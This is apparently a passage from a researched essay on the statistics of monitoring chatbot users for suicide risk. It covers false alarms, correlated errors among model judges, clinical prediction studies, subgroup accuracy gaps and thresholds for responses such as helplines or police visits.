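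Checking more often raises the share of people who get at least one false alarm. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* modelled healthy 50-year-olds taking a bowel cancer test with a specificity of 98%. By age 74, about 18% would have had a false positive if tested every two years, and about 30% if tested every year. A chatbot monitor might run every week or even on every message, which would give it many more chances to flag someone wrongly.

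### Why ten flags are not ten pieces of evidence

Repeated flags on the same user are not fully independent evidence. If they were, two flags would multiply the odds that the user is at risk by 90 × 90 = 8,100, raising the probability from 0.15% to 92%, and a third would raise it above 99%.

But the value of a second flag depends on how much more likely it is for a person at risk than for a well person *who has already had one false flag*. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of people at risk again the next week. If it also flags 80% of the wrongly flagged people again, because they are still writing the same novel, the LR+ of the second flag is only 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1, and the probability rises from 12% to 13%. Daniel's twentieth flag adds almost no information to his first, because all his flags have the same cause.

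Research on language models as judges offers a way to put a number on this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose between pairs of chatbot replies and measured how often they made the same mistakes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these ten judges, it comes to about 3.5. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

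The experiment had different judges assess one item, whereas a monitor would check the same person ten times, so it is only an analogy. Still, the formula suggests that the benefit of a long record is limited, because the result approaches 1/ρ as n grows. If a monitor's errors about a person had a correlation of 0.5 from week to week, years of checking would never be worth more than two independent checks.

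Hospital alerts are also concentrated among returning patients. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (2020), Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues applied a model that predicts suicide attempts to 1.4 million mental health visits in Northern California. If the top 5% of scores triggered alerts, a typical weekday would have had 162 visits with alerts, but only two when counting just patients' first visits in the study. Later visits outnumbered first visits by only about five to one, which explains just part of the drop. The researchers note that the extra work for staff depends partly on how they handle repeat alerts about the same patient.

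Some repeat flags add information. If Maya's messages go from passive thoughts to a plan, the new flag has a new cause, which a count of flags would not show.

### When a second check helps

Suppose the 11,335 people flagged at 99% specificity go through a second, slower check, like the one in Ash, that confirms 90% of the true cases and clears 95% of the false alarms.

| | True cases flagged | False alarms | PPV |
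|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Second check with independent errors | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |
| Second check with shared errors | 1,283 | 4,993 | 20% |

The second check works well if its errors are independent of the first check's, because it starts with odds of about 1 to 7 instead of 1 to 666. However, adding it raises the number of missed cases from 150 to 285 out of 1,500, and no second check can recover the people the first one missed.

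The last row assumes that the second check repeats half of the first check's false alarms and confirms 95% of its true cases. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first. The second check therefore misses fewer true cases here than an independent check would, but it leaves ten times as many false alarms.

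A second check may not be very independent of the first just because it uses another company's AI model. Hossain and colleagues tested one judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On one set of comparisons, the three were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as pairs of Google's Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing leading models with weaker, openly available ones, although the best trio of leading models was slightly more accurate by majority vote on the same set of comparisons.

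Running the same model again helps even less with systematic mistakes. Repetition removes errors caused by chance variation between readings, but a model that mistakes a story for a confession will probably do so again. In the Ash audit's random sample, the judge flagged five harmless conversations in at least three of its four readings.

A second check is most useful when it has information the first one lacked, such as Daniel's earlier mention of the novel. Asking him would be even better. Some mistakes will still get through. OpenAI says that even a reviewed notification to a Trusted Contact may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

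People can't review every flag, however. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the assumed monitor would produce 13.6 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers. People can check flags only after an automated check has discarded most of them, or only for a small group, such as users who have named a contact.

### Why a low base rate also makes accuracy hard to measure

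All these calculations assume that the sensitivity and specificity are known. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) argue that when an outcome is rare, researchers need huge samples to build and test a prediction model, and the finished model still looks poor.

Fanshawe and Fazel illustrate the sample-size problem with a single risk factor that doubles the risk of an outcome from 1% to 2%. If half the population has the factor, researchers need more than 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting its effect. If only 10% have it, they need more than 14,000. A model with many factors needs far more people, and a common rule of thumb is at least ten outcome events for each factor examined. One study that Fanshawe and Fazel cite examined 2,978 factors with 222 suicide events.

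A larger sample can measure a model's accuracy more precisely without improving it. At a base rate of 1%, a model needs a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 11 to reach a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10%, 33 to reach 25% and 99 to reach 50%. Fanshawe and Fazel consider ratios this high unrealistic for predicting suicide.

In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models and 29 tests of models on new data, and judged the sample too small in 77% of these. The typical model was built from 137 outcomes, with fewer than two for each candidate term.

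A chatbot company has much more data, but it still needs someone to determine which users are true cases. To find 100 true cases at a base rate of 0.15%, clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 67,000 randomly chosen users. If the monitor had caught 90 of those 100, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%. Reading only the flagged conversations would be much quicker and would give the PPV directly, but it wouldn't reveal the missed cases. In the example with 99% specificity, there are 150 missed cases among 988,665 unflagged users, or one in about 6,600.

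Specificity is easier to estimate because harmless conversations are plentiful, but a small error in the estimate can greatly change the PPV. If clinicians check 600 users without signs of risk and find no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5%. At that rate the assumed monitor has a PPV of 21%, compared with 57% at a rate of 0.1%. Clinicians would need to check about 3,000 such users without finding a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

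### The argument against monitoring

Low base rates are the basis of a common argument against trying to identify people at risk of suicide. Applied to chatbots, it runs roughly like this:

1. Suicide is rare among users.
2. When an outcome is rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms.
3. Therefore, companies should not monitor.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps. Smoke detectors mostly go off because of cooking, but people keep them because a false alarm does much less harm than a fire. The argument also needs the premise that acting on false alarms does more harm than acting on true ones does good.

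A response is worthwhile when PPV × B is greater than (1 − PPV) × H, where B is the benefit of responding to a true case and H is the harm of responding to a false one. At a PPV of 57%, the benefit can be somewhat smaller than the harm. At 12%, it has to be at least 7.4 times the harm, and at 0.1%, about 1,000 times. Showing a helpline number might be worthwhile even at 0.1%, but sending the police to someone's home almost certainly wouldn't be.

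Critics of clinical prediction usually worry about serious responses to a high-risk result. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* quotes their concern that models would expose many patients to "excessive intrusion or coercion". Teismann and colleagues point out that a high-risk label can delay trauma treatment and restrict a patient's freedom of movement. They reject prediction only as a basis for high-stakes decisions about individuals, and leave room for using it to direct resources towards groups.

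Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, defend prediction by arguing that a low PPV may not be a problem if the response is harmless and has other benefits. They cite an economic study of American primary care, which assumed a specificity of 95%. It found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls was worth the cost if at least 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. The threshold for a course of cognitive behavioural therapy was 0.2%. A model with a PPV of 0.1% would therefore justify the safety planning and phone calls but not the therapy. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* similarly rules out relying on such models for involuntary treatment but not for low-risk help.

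A weakness of this defence is that if a response is so harmless that false alarms don't matter, a company could offer it to everyone without monitoring anybody. Spittal and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals should give every patient treated for self-harm a proper assessment and aftercare, whatever their predicted risk. Monitoring is easiest to justify for responses that are too costly or annoying to give to everyone but do little damage when they reach the wrong person.

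The argument is also much weaker against detecting suicidal thoughts than against predicting suicide. A user who describes a suicide plan has expressed suicidal thoughts, whether or not they would have acted on them, and a chatbot can respond to what they said without estimating their chance of dying. Teismann and colleagues describe a similar approach for clinicians, who assess how severe the suicidal thoughts are now and act because the possible harm is grave rather than because they predict a suicide.

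## How well clinical suicide prediction has worked

After decades of trying to predict suicide with poor results, clinicians began to favour judging how severe a patient's condition is now. A hospital knows its patients' names, diagnoses and past suicide attempts, and researchers can look up later deaths in a register. A chatbot company lacks this information, so medical studies are probably the best guide to how accurate a user-level risk score could be.

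### Records, questionnaires and judgement

The simplest way to assess suicide risk is for a clinician to interview the patient and make a judgement. Questionnaires turn a patient's answers into a score. The last question of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, for example, asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves.

Statistical models mostly use health records. They combine facts such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital visits and earlier suicide attempts into one estimate of risk, and machine-learning models can search thousands of these facts for useful combinations. The models usually predict death by suicide, or self-harm that leads to hospital treatment, within a period of 30 days to several years.

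*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models from papers published since 1966, covering about 20 million people and 106,902 suicides. The models most often used a previous suicide attempt or other self-harm as a risk factor (68 models). Fifty used depression and 31 used suicidal thoughts.

The odds of dying by suicide were 7.7 times as high in the higher-risk groups as in the lower-risk groups. Despite this strong association, the higher-risk groups included only 44% of the people who died by suicide, along with 16% of those who did not, which gives a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of about 2.8. In the 36 cohort studies, which track everyone in a defined group, the pooled positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people classed as higher-risk who died by suicide, was 2.8%.

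Even these figures are probably too favourable. The review left out tests of finished models on new data, and when a paper reported several models of the same type, the reviewers used the one with the highest odds ratio. Some studies with weak results also seem to have gone unpublished.

Newer methods had not clearly improved prediction. The pooled odds ratio was 11.6 for machine-learning models and 4.7 for clinicians' judgement, but both estimates were uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference. Results did not detectably differ by year of publication. Among the models that used neither machine learning nor clinical judgement, those with more risk factors did no better than those with fewer.

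Teismann and colleagues describe another meta-analysis, by Woodford and colleagues, of clinicians' predictions about patients leaving hospital. The clinicians had classified 70% of the patients who later injured themselves as not at risk. About 80% of the patients they classified as high-risk did not later injure themselves.

### Machine learning since 2015

Spittal and colleagues reviewed only studies of machine learning. They found 53, published between 2015 and 2025, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The table shows their pooled results.

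| Outcome | Study design | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The PPVs are based on the average rates in the cohort studies, which were 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either. For an LR+ of 10, the team calculated that the PPV could range from 0.1% to 66%, depending on the rate used.

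In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues gave the models some advantages by usually choosing each study's best-fitting model and its longest follow-up, which produces the highest positive predictive value (PPV). They judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

They conclude that machine learning is no better than the older risk scales, but the evidence is mixed. The cohort models for suicide identified about the same share of deaths as the predictions in the 2021 review (45% against 44%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the other people (5% against 16%). However, the two reviews covered different kinds of patients, so the lower false-alarm rate may not mean the models are better. The AUROC was worse in the newer review, at 0.69 compared with 0.79 in the older one.

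The models would have to become much better to be useful for individual patients. Spittal and colleagues consider the positive predictive value (PPV) high enough only with a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of at least 50 where 6.5% of patients have the outcome within a year, or at least 20 where 16% do. A high enough PPV is harder to reach over shorter periods because fewer patients have the outcome. About 6.5% of patients who leave a psychiatric hospital need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% do within four weeks. At the four-week rate, even an LR+ of 20 gives a PPV of 30%.

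### How case-control studies flatter a model

In a case-control study, researchers choose a group of people who have had the outcome and compare them with a group who have not. This is practical for studying rare outcomes, but there are two ways it can make a model look better than it is.

The first is the artificially high base rate discussed earlier. In one study in the review, Cansel and colleagues compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Those who had attempted suicide made up 45% of the 218 participants, and the PPV was 83.5%. At the 2.1% rate from the cohort studies, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12%.

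Second, the comparison may be too easy. A patient in crisis is easier to distinguish from a healthy volunteer than from another distressed patient in the same clinic, and changing the assumed base rate doesn't correct for this. This may be why pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies but 46% in cohort studies.

The positive likelihood ratio doesn't show this difference, because it was almost the same for both designs (9.2 and 9.4). The case-control models caught far more cases but also wrongly flagged nearly twice as many other people, so the ratio between the two rates barely changed. If a company published only this ratio for its monitor, readers couldn't tell whether the monitor misses a fifth of cases or half.

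Verily's test of its filter on crises and routine health questions had the same weakness.

### From suicidal thoughts to death

A chat log is much better evidence of suicidal thoughts than of future behaviour, so it matters how closely thoughts and behaviour are linked. In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled 71 studies with data on whether people had been assessed as having suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide, covering 4.7 million people and 5,811 suicides.

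| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in cohort studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other settings | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |
| All studies | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |

About 60% of the people who died by suicide, and nearly 80% of those outside psychiatric care, had not expressed suicidal ideation when assessed. Expressing it was stronger evidence of suicide risk outside psychiatric care, where the figures give a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of about 5.5, compared with 2.4 among psychiatric patients. But suicide is so rare outside psychiatric care that only 0.3% of the people there who expressed suicidal ideation died by suicide during the study.

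Teismann and colleagues illustrate the same point with a study of more than 80,000 people who answered the PHQ-9. About 1 in 3,000 of those who reported no suicidal thoughts died by suicide during the study period. The rate was ten times as high among those who reported such thoughts nearly every day, but still only about 0.3%. These figures count only deaths, so some of the other 99.7% may still have been in danger or needed help.

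Many people who died without having expressed suicidal thoughts probably developed them after the assessment. Follow-up in McHugh and colleagues' cohort studies lasted nine years on average, and suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours. It is also common for people to hide suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues cite research in which 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had not told anyone. In other studies, 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

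The risk also varies with the content of the thoughts. In the four studies that recorded suicide plans or threats, people who had made them had 8.5 times the odds of later suicide, compared with 3.2 times for suicidal thoughts in studies that didn't specify the kind. Four studies are not many, but the result gives some support to grading severity instead of only checking whether someone has mentioned suicide.

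### The dispute over risk categories

In a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues that Teismann and colleagues discuss, 5.5% of psychiatric patients classed as high-risk died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of other patients. The high-risk patients were about six times as likely to die by suicide, but about 95% of them did not, and 44% of the patients who died by suicide had not been classed as high-risk.

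The critics want to abandon risk categories. In England's national guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who leaves hospital. The guideline for Australia and New Zealand also does not recommend using risk groups to allocate care after self-harm.

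The critics would instead offer everyone a needs assessment, in which the clinician asks what led to the crisis, what keeps it going and what would help. It covers problems that can change, such as heavy drinking, and difficult dates ahead, such as an anniversary or a court case. Teismann and colleagues say patients usually take about ten minutes to tell the story of the crisis. They report that a mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast had 35% fewer patients return after another suicide attempt when it replaced risk categories with an assessment of needs and severity. They acknowledge that a needs assessment gives no clear rule about when to intervene, or with whom.

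Seyedsalehi and Fazel think many of the criticisms are outdated. They agree that dividing people into high and low risk is crude, because it treats people just above and just below the threshold as very different. But a model can instead give each person a probability, as heart disease risk calculators do. Clinicians can then choose a different threshold for each treatment. On this view, a low PPV at one threshold is a poor reason to reject the whole model.

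OxSATS, a calculator developed by a team that Fazel led, uses 11 facts about a person to estimate their chance of dying by suicide in the year after going to hospital for self-harm. The team used Swedish records on more than 37,000 people. In a test on new data, the calculator's c-index, a measure of ranking similar to AUROC, was 0.77, and its predicted risks were close to the observed ones.

Accurate probabilities help, but they aren't enough to make a model useful. If 2% of patients die by suicide, a calculator that gives every patient a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide whom to treat. When a treatment is either given or withheld, someone also has to choose a risk cut-off.

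An example helps to locate the real disagreement. Suppose 1,000 people have had hospital treatment for self-harm and 20 will die by suicide within a year. A model with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% divides them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 942 |
| Deaths by suicide within a year | 9 | 11 |
| Risk | 15.5% | 1.2% |

The model should change a decision only if the response is worthwhile for someone with a 15.5% risk but not for someone with a 1.2% risk. A careful conversation and a follow-up appointment are surely worthwhile even at 1.2%, so everyone should get them and the model is unnecessary for that decision. Detaining people against their will is hard to justify even at 15.5%, because about 49 of the 58 people at that risk would not have died.

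The two sides therefore disagree mainly about measures in between, such as intensive therapy with limited places. A supporter would offer the places to the 58 flagged patients, who include nearly half of those who will die. A critic would worry about the other 11 deaths, because a low score can reassure staff and lead them to do less. Accuracy statistics cannot show which effect is larger, because that depends on the treatment and on how staff behave. Seyedsalehi and Fazel call for trials of whether using a model improves patients' outcomes, and in 2024 they knew of none for suicide prediction.

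### Whether acting on predictions helped

The best-known attempt to act on predictions is REACH VET, a programme in the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans. Each month, its model predicts every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, the model flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, about 6,800 people a month in 2021. A coordinator tells each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and gets in touch to offer more support.

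It is difficult to measure whether acting on the model's scores helps, because the model tends to flag people when they are at their worst, and many would improve anyway. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by comparing changes in four groups totalling 173,313 people. The groups were flagged patients and patients with scores just below the cut-off, both during the programme and in an earlier period when nobody acted on the scores.

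During the programme, the share of flagged patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before the flag and the six months after it. Among patients just below the cut-off, it fell by 4 points. Before the programme, the falls were 7 points and 3 points. Flagged patients therefore improved by 6 points more than patients just below the cut-off during the programme, and by 4 points more before it, which suggests a benefit of about 2 points.

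McCarthy and colleagues estimated a benefit of 5 points after adjusting for age and sex. The adjustment more than doubled the effect, which is odd because the groups were similar in age and sex, so the lower, unadjusted figure seems safer to use. Flagged patients also missed fewer appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan, which sets out what to do in a crisis.

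The REACH VET programme had no detectable effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, followed patients for up to two years. They estimated that the programme reduced suicides by 8% over two years, but the results were compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference in suicides over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

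The model's accuracy limits what the programme can achieve. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports a PPV of 0.05% for suicide across all patients, and the model missed 98.1% of deaths. The 0.1% of patients it flagged accounted for the other 1.9%, about 19 times the share expected by chance. Even if outreach halved suicides among flagged patients, it would prevent only about 1% of the deaths that the model was meant to predict.

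A randomised trial produced a more worrying result. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Gregory Simon and colleagues randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients to three groups. All had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire. One group continued with usual care, one was also offered regular check-ins and help with follow-up care, and one was offered online lessons in skills such as mindfulness and paced breathing. Staff made both offers mainly through online messages.

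Offering people check-ins or online lessons in dialectical behavior therapy skills did not reduce self-harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reported that, over 18 months, 172 people offered check-ins had fatal or non-fatal self-harm, compared with 206 offered the lessons and 162 in usual care. The risk was 29% higher with the lessons than with usual care, or about seven more people with self-harm per 1,000, although the true increase could have been as small as 2%.

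Fewer than four in ten people took up either offer. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project* page reports that risk was highest among patients who started a programme and stopped within three months. People may have stopped because they were getting worse, so this doesn't show that stopping caused harm. The researchers told Psychiatric News (2022) that the results are evidence against these low-intensity programmes, but not against looking for people at risk.

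The patients in the trial had reported suicidal thoughts themselves, so it didn't test a prediction model. That makes it more relevant to chatbots, which also send on-screen messages in response to what people disclose. The trial also suggests that a gentle response can do harm, which weakens the argument that false alarms don't matter when the response is gentle.

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested whether clinicians act on a model's warnings. At neurology clinics in Tennessee, a model estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the study randomly assigned the clinician to see either a pop-up alert or a small notice in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to ask about suicide risk in 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% with only the notice.

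The trial measured what clinicians did, not whether patients were safer. Its results also cast doubt on the model's probabilities. The average estimate was a little over 3%, which meant about 19 of the 561 patients would be expected to attempt suicide within 30 days, but the researchers found no recorded attempts in either group. Medical records miss some attempts, but the gap is large. Screening can't explain it, because clinicians screened hardly anyone in the group without pop-ups.

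*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger trial, planned or under way, in three US health systems, where clinics start using a risk model at different, randomly chosen times. In usual care, screening may end when a patient skips the PHQ-9 or denies having suicidal thoughts. A model that uses health records could still flag that patient as at risk.

### Unequal accuracy across racial groups

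A model that predicts well on average can predict poorly for a particular group. Yates Coley and colleagues studied models that predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021). The top 10% of one model's scores included 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, but 10% among Black patients and 28% among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, who had the highest suicide rate.

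Coley attributes the difference between groups to developers tuning models to work best across the whole population, which favours the largest group. Of the visits in the data that preceded a suicide, 2,134 were by White patients and only 65 by Black patients. A lower suicide rate among the Black patients probably also contributed, because a single cut-off will flag fewer people in a group with lower average risk. A lower rate can't explain the poor result for patients with no recorded race.

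Newer methods haven't removed the problem. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* compares older machine learning with deep learning and reports lower sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients. In some tests, the models identified no suicide attempts among Black patients. But one test included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide and another only twelve, which is too few to measure the gap well.

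Some groups are almost absent from the data. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested existing models on 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian. Researchers had checked one of these models on a sample with no patients recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native. Spittal and colleagues calculate a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of only 1.3 from the paper's results, so clinicians could learn almost nothing from a flag.

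A chatbot company may not know its users' race and so may be unable to check for such gaps. It would also need to compare results across languages and dialects, because its monitor assesses risk from how people write.

### What carries over to chat logs

The clinical accuracy figures don't transfer directly to chatbots. The most common input to clinical models is a past suicide attempt or self-harm, which a chatbot has on record only if the user mentions it. The chatbot can't check whether the account is true, or whether the person typing is the same one who typed last week. Clinical models also haven't been tested on cases like that of Daniel, the novelist, because his drafts wouldn't be in his medical record.

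One clear advantage of a chat log is timing. In most of the studies linking suicidal thoughts to death, researchers asked about the thoughts once and then followed people for years. A chat log may record what someone is thinking tonight, including things they have told nobody else. McHugh and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether measurements closer to the event predict suicide better. If they do, the benefit would come mainly from recognising a current disclosure, which doesn't require a long history of conversations.

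*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* used records of about 25.8 million visits and found that adding detail about when events occurred did not improve suicide predictions. A chat history might still improve them, since conversations contain much more than appointments and prescriptions, but the ChatGPT-history study, with an LR+ of about 1.5 for depression, gives little reason to assume that it would.

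The trials also depended on things a chatbot company doesn't have. REACH VET could alert a clinician who already knew the patient, and the people in Simon's trial were already receiving health care, but a chatbot user may have no doctor to contact. Dent and colleagues could look up every patient in national death records, and their main problem was having too few patients. A large chatbot company has more than enough users, but it usually can't find out which of them have died.

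## What a false alarm costs under each kind of response

Most of the harm from a false alarm comes from what the chatbot company decides to do about the person it flagged. Many American school districts use a program called Gaggle to scan students' accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. In Kansas, it flagged a student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In Tennessee, it flagged a 13-year-old girl for an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which she had made in a chat with classmates. Police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a jail cell.

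*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes both cases. The Tennessee girl suffered far more than the Kansas student, partly because state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated her joke as a teachable moment.

### The probability at which to act

The earlier comparison of benefit and harm also gives a threshold for acting. With p for the probability that a flagged person is a true case, B for the net benefit of responding to a true case and C for the harm of responding to anyone else, pB > (1 − p)C rearranges to:

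p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on how large the harm is compared with the benefit. When Maya asks for help with her thank-you letter, the chatbot could ask how she has been since she lost her job. If she is in danger, she might talk about it, and if she isn't, she loses a few seconds. If the benefit of asking when she is in danger is 200 times the harm of asking when she isn't, the chatbot should ask whenever the probability that she is in danger is above 1/201, or about 0.5%.

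A police visit might save the life of a user at risk, but it could also frighten and humiliate someone who was only writing to her sister. If the harm of a false alarm is half the benefit of a correct one, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. These ratios are guesses, but the table shows how quickly the threshold rises with the harm.

| Harm of a needless response, as a share of the benefit of a needed one | Act when the probability exceeds |
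|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1/200 | 0.5% |
| 1/10 | 9% |
| 1/2 | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |

In the earlier example, the monitor with 99% specificity had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. At that PPV, a flag would justify the responses in the first three rows but not the last three.

B depends on both the value of a life and how likely the response is to change what happens. A response that prevents one in ten of the deaths that would otherwise occur is worth a tenth as much as one that prevents them all. Setting B to the full value of a life ignores this difference and would push every threshold close to zero. If a response makes things worse for people in danger, B is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify the response.

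The probability also has to refer to the danger that the response is meant to address. The 12% is the share of flagged users who have expressed suicidal planning or intent. If one in twenty of the users in that 12% were in danger tonight, the probability relevant to a police visit would be 0.6%.

A response that is worthwhile even for unflagged users can be given to everyone without a monitor. In the earlier example, about 0.015% of unflagged users had explicit signs, so the monitor is useful only for responses with thresholds between 0.015% and 12%.

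Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend comparing a model's benefits and harms over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis. It subtracts the false flags from the true ones, after weighting each false flag by the odds at the threshold t:

net benefit = (true flags − false flags × t / (1 − t)) / number of users

With 1,350 true flags and 9,985 false ones among a million users, a 1% threshold gives a net benefit equal to catching 1,249 people with no false alarms. At 10%, the figure falls to 241. At 20%, the net benefit is negative, so the company would do better to ignore the flags.

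Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that the right threshold can differ between patients. A clinician might admit someone who lives alone at a lower level of risk than someone whose family is at home. A chatbot company usually won't know whether a user lives alone.

### What follow-up calls have to achieve

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated these benefits and costs in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, the economic study behind Seyedsalehi and Fazel's defence of prediction. They simulated American adults with a family doctor. Each flagged patient had an assessment costing $76, followed by one of two programmes. One was a safety plan with about four phone calls, which cost $96 and cut suicide attempts by 17%. The other was a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and cut attempts by 53%.

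The team counted a programme as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health. At a specificity of 95%, the requirements were:

| | Safety plan and calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV for a suicide attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV for death by suicide | 0.07% | 0.2% |

At a PPV of 0.8%, more than 99% of flags are false, but the calls are still worth their cost. By the study's figures, the programme would have to reach about 750 flagged people to prevent one attempt, and about 8,500 to prevent one death. Ross and colleagues compare this with ordinary preventive medicine. American guidelines recommend drugs for some heart patients once their yearly risk of a stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%, and for people with low bone density once their yearly risk of a hip fracture exceeds 0.3%. Several existing models already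 met the requirement for the calls, with PPVs of 2% to 6% for attempts.

These thresholds depend heavily on how well the programmes work. When the team halved the assumed effect of the calls, the required PPV for attempts doubled to 1.6%, and if the calls prevented no attempts, no PPV would be high enough. Most of the evidence for that effect came from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that such programmes help people found by screening ordinary outpatients. In Gregory Simon's trial, published a year later, offering outreach to outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts did not reduce self-harm.

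The model also left out any harm from being flagged, such as stigma, because no data existed for primary care. Even a small harm could roughly double the required PPV. The assessment and calls cost about $172 per person, which is equivalent to about ten hours of full health if a year of full health is valued at $150,000. Feeling 5% worse for eight days because of the flag would be a loss of about the same size.

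Showing a message costs a chatbot company almost nothing, so in deciding whether to show one, the effect on the person will usually matter more than the expense.

### Careful replies, helplines and refusals

The mildest response is to change how the chatbot replies. Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), a method that trains ordinary people to ask someone directly about suicide, encourage them to accept help and connect them with it. One person they consulted wondered whether chatbots could play a similar role.

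Asking also provides information that the monitor didn't have. Suppose that 12% of flagged users are at risk, that 60% of those say so when asked, and that 5% of the others give an answer that looks like a yes. A yes raises the probability of risk from 12% to 62%. A no lowers it only to about 5%, because many people at risk deny it. Daniel can explain that he is writing a novel, which makes every later judgement about him more accurate. The main harm comes from asking repeatedly, because a chatbot that asks about his safety on every page will soon be useless to him.

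Showing a helpline message by mistake does only slightly more harm, and the message can reach someone who didn't know the service existed. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a phone number is not a safety plan, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider connects the patient directly to further care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. A helpline message is more like an electronic referral than a warm handoff.

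Repeated helpline messages probably help less each time. OpenAI told a court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times before he died. His case shows that a company can give the approved response repeatedly without getting the person to safety, though one case can't show how well helpline messages work in general.

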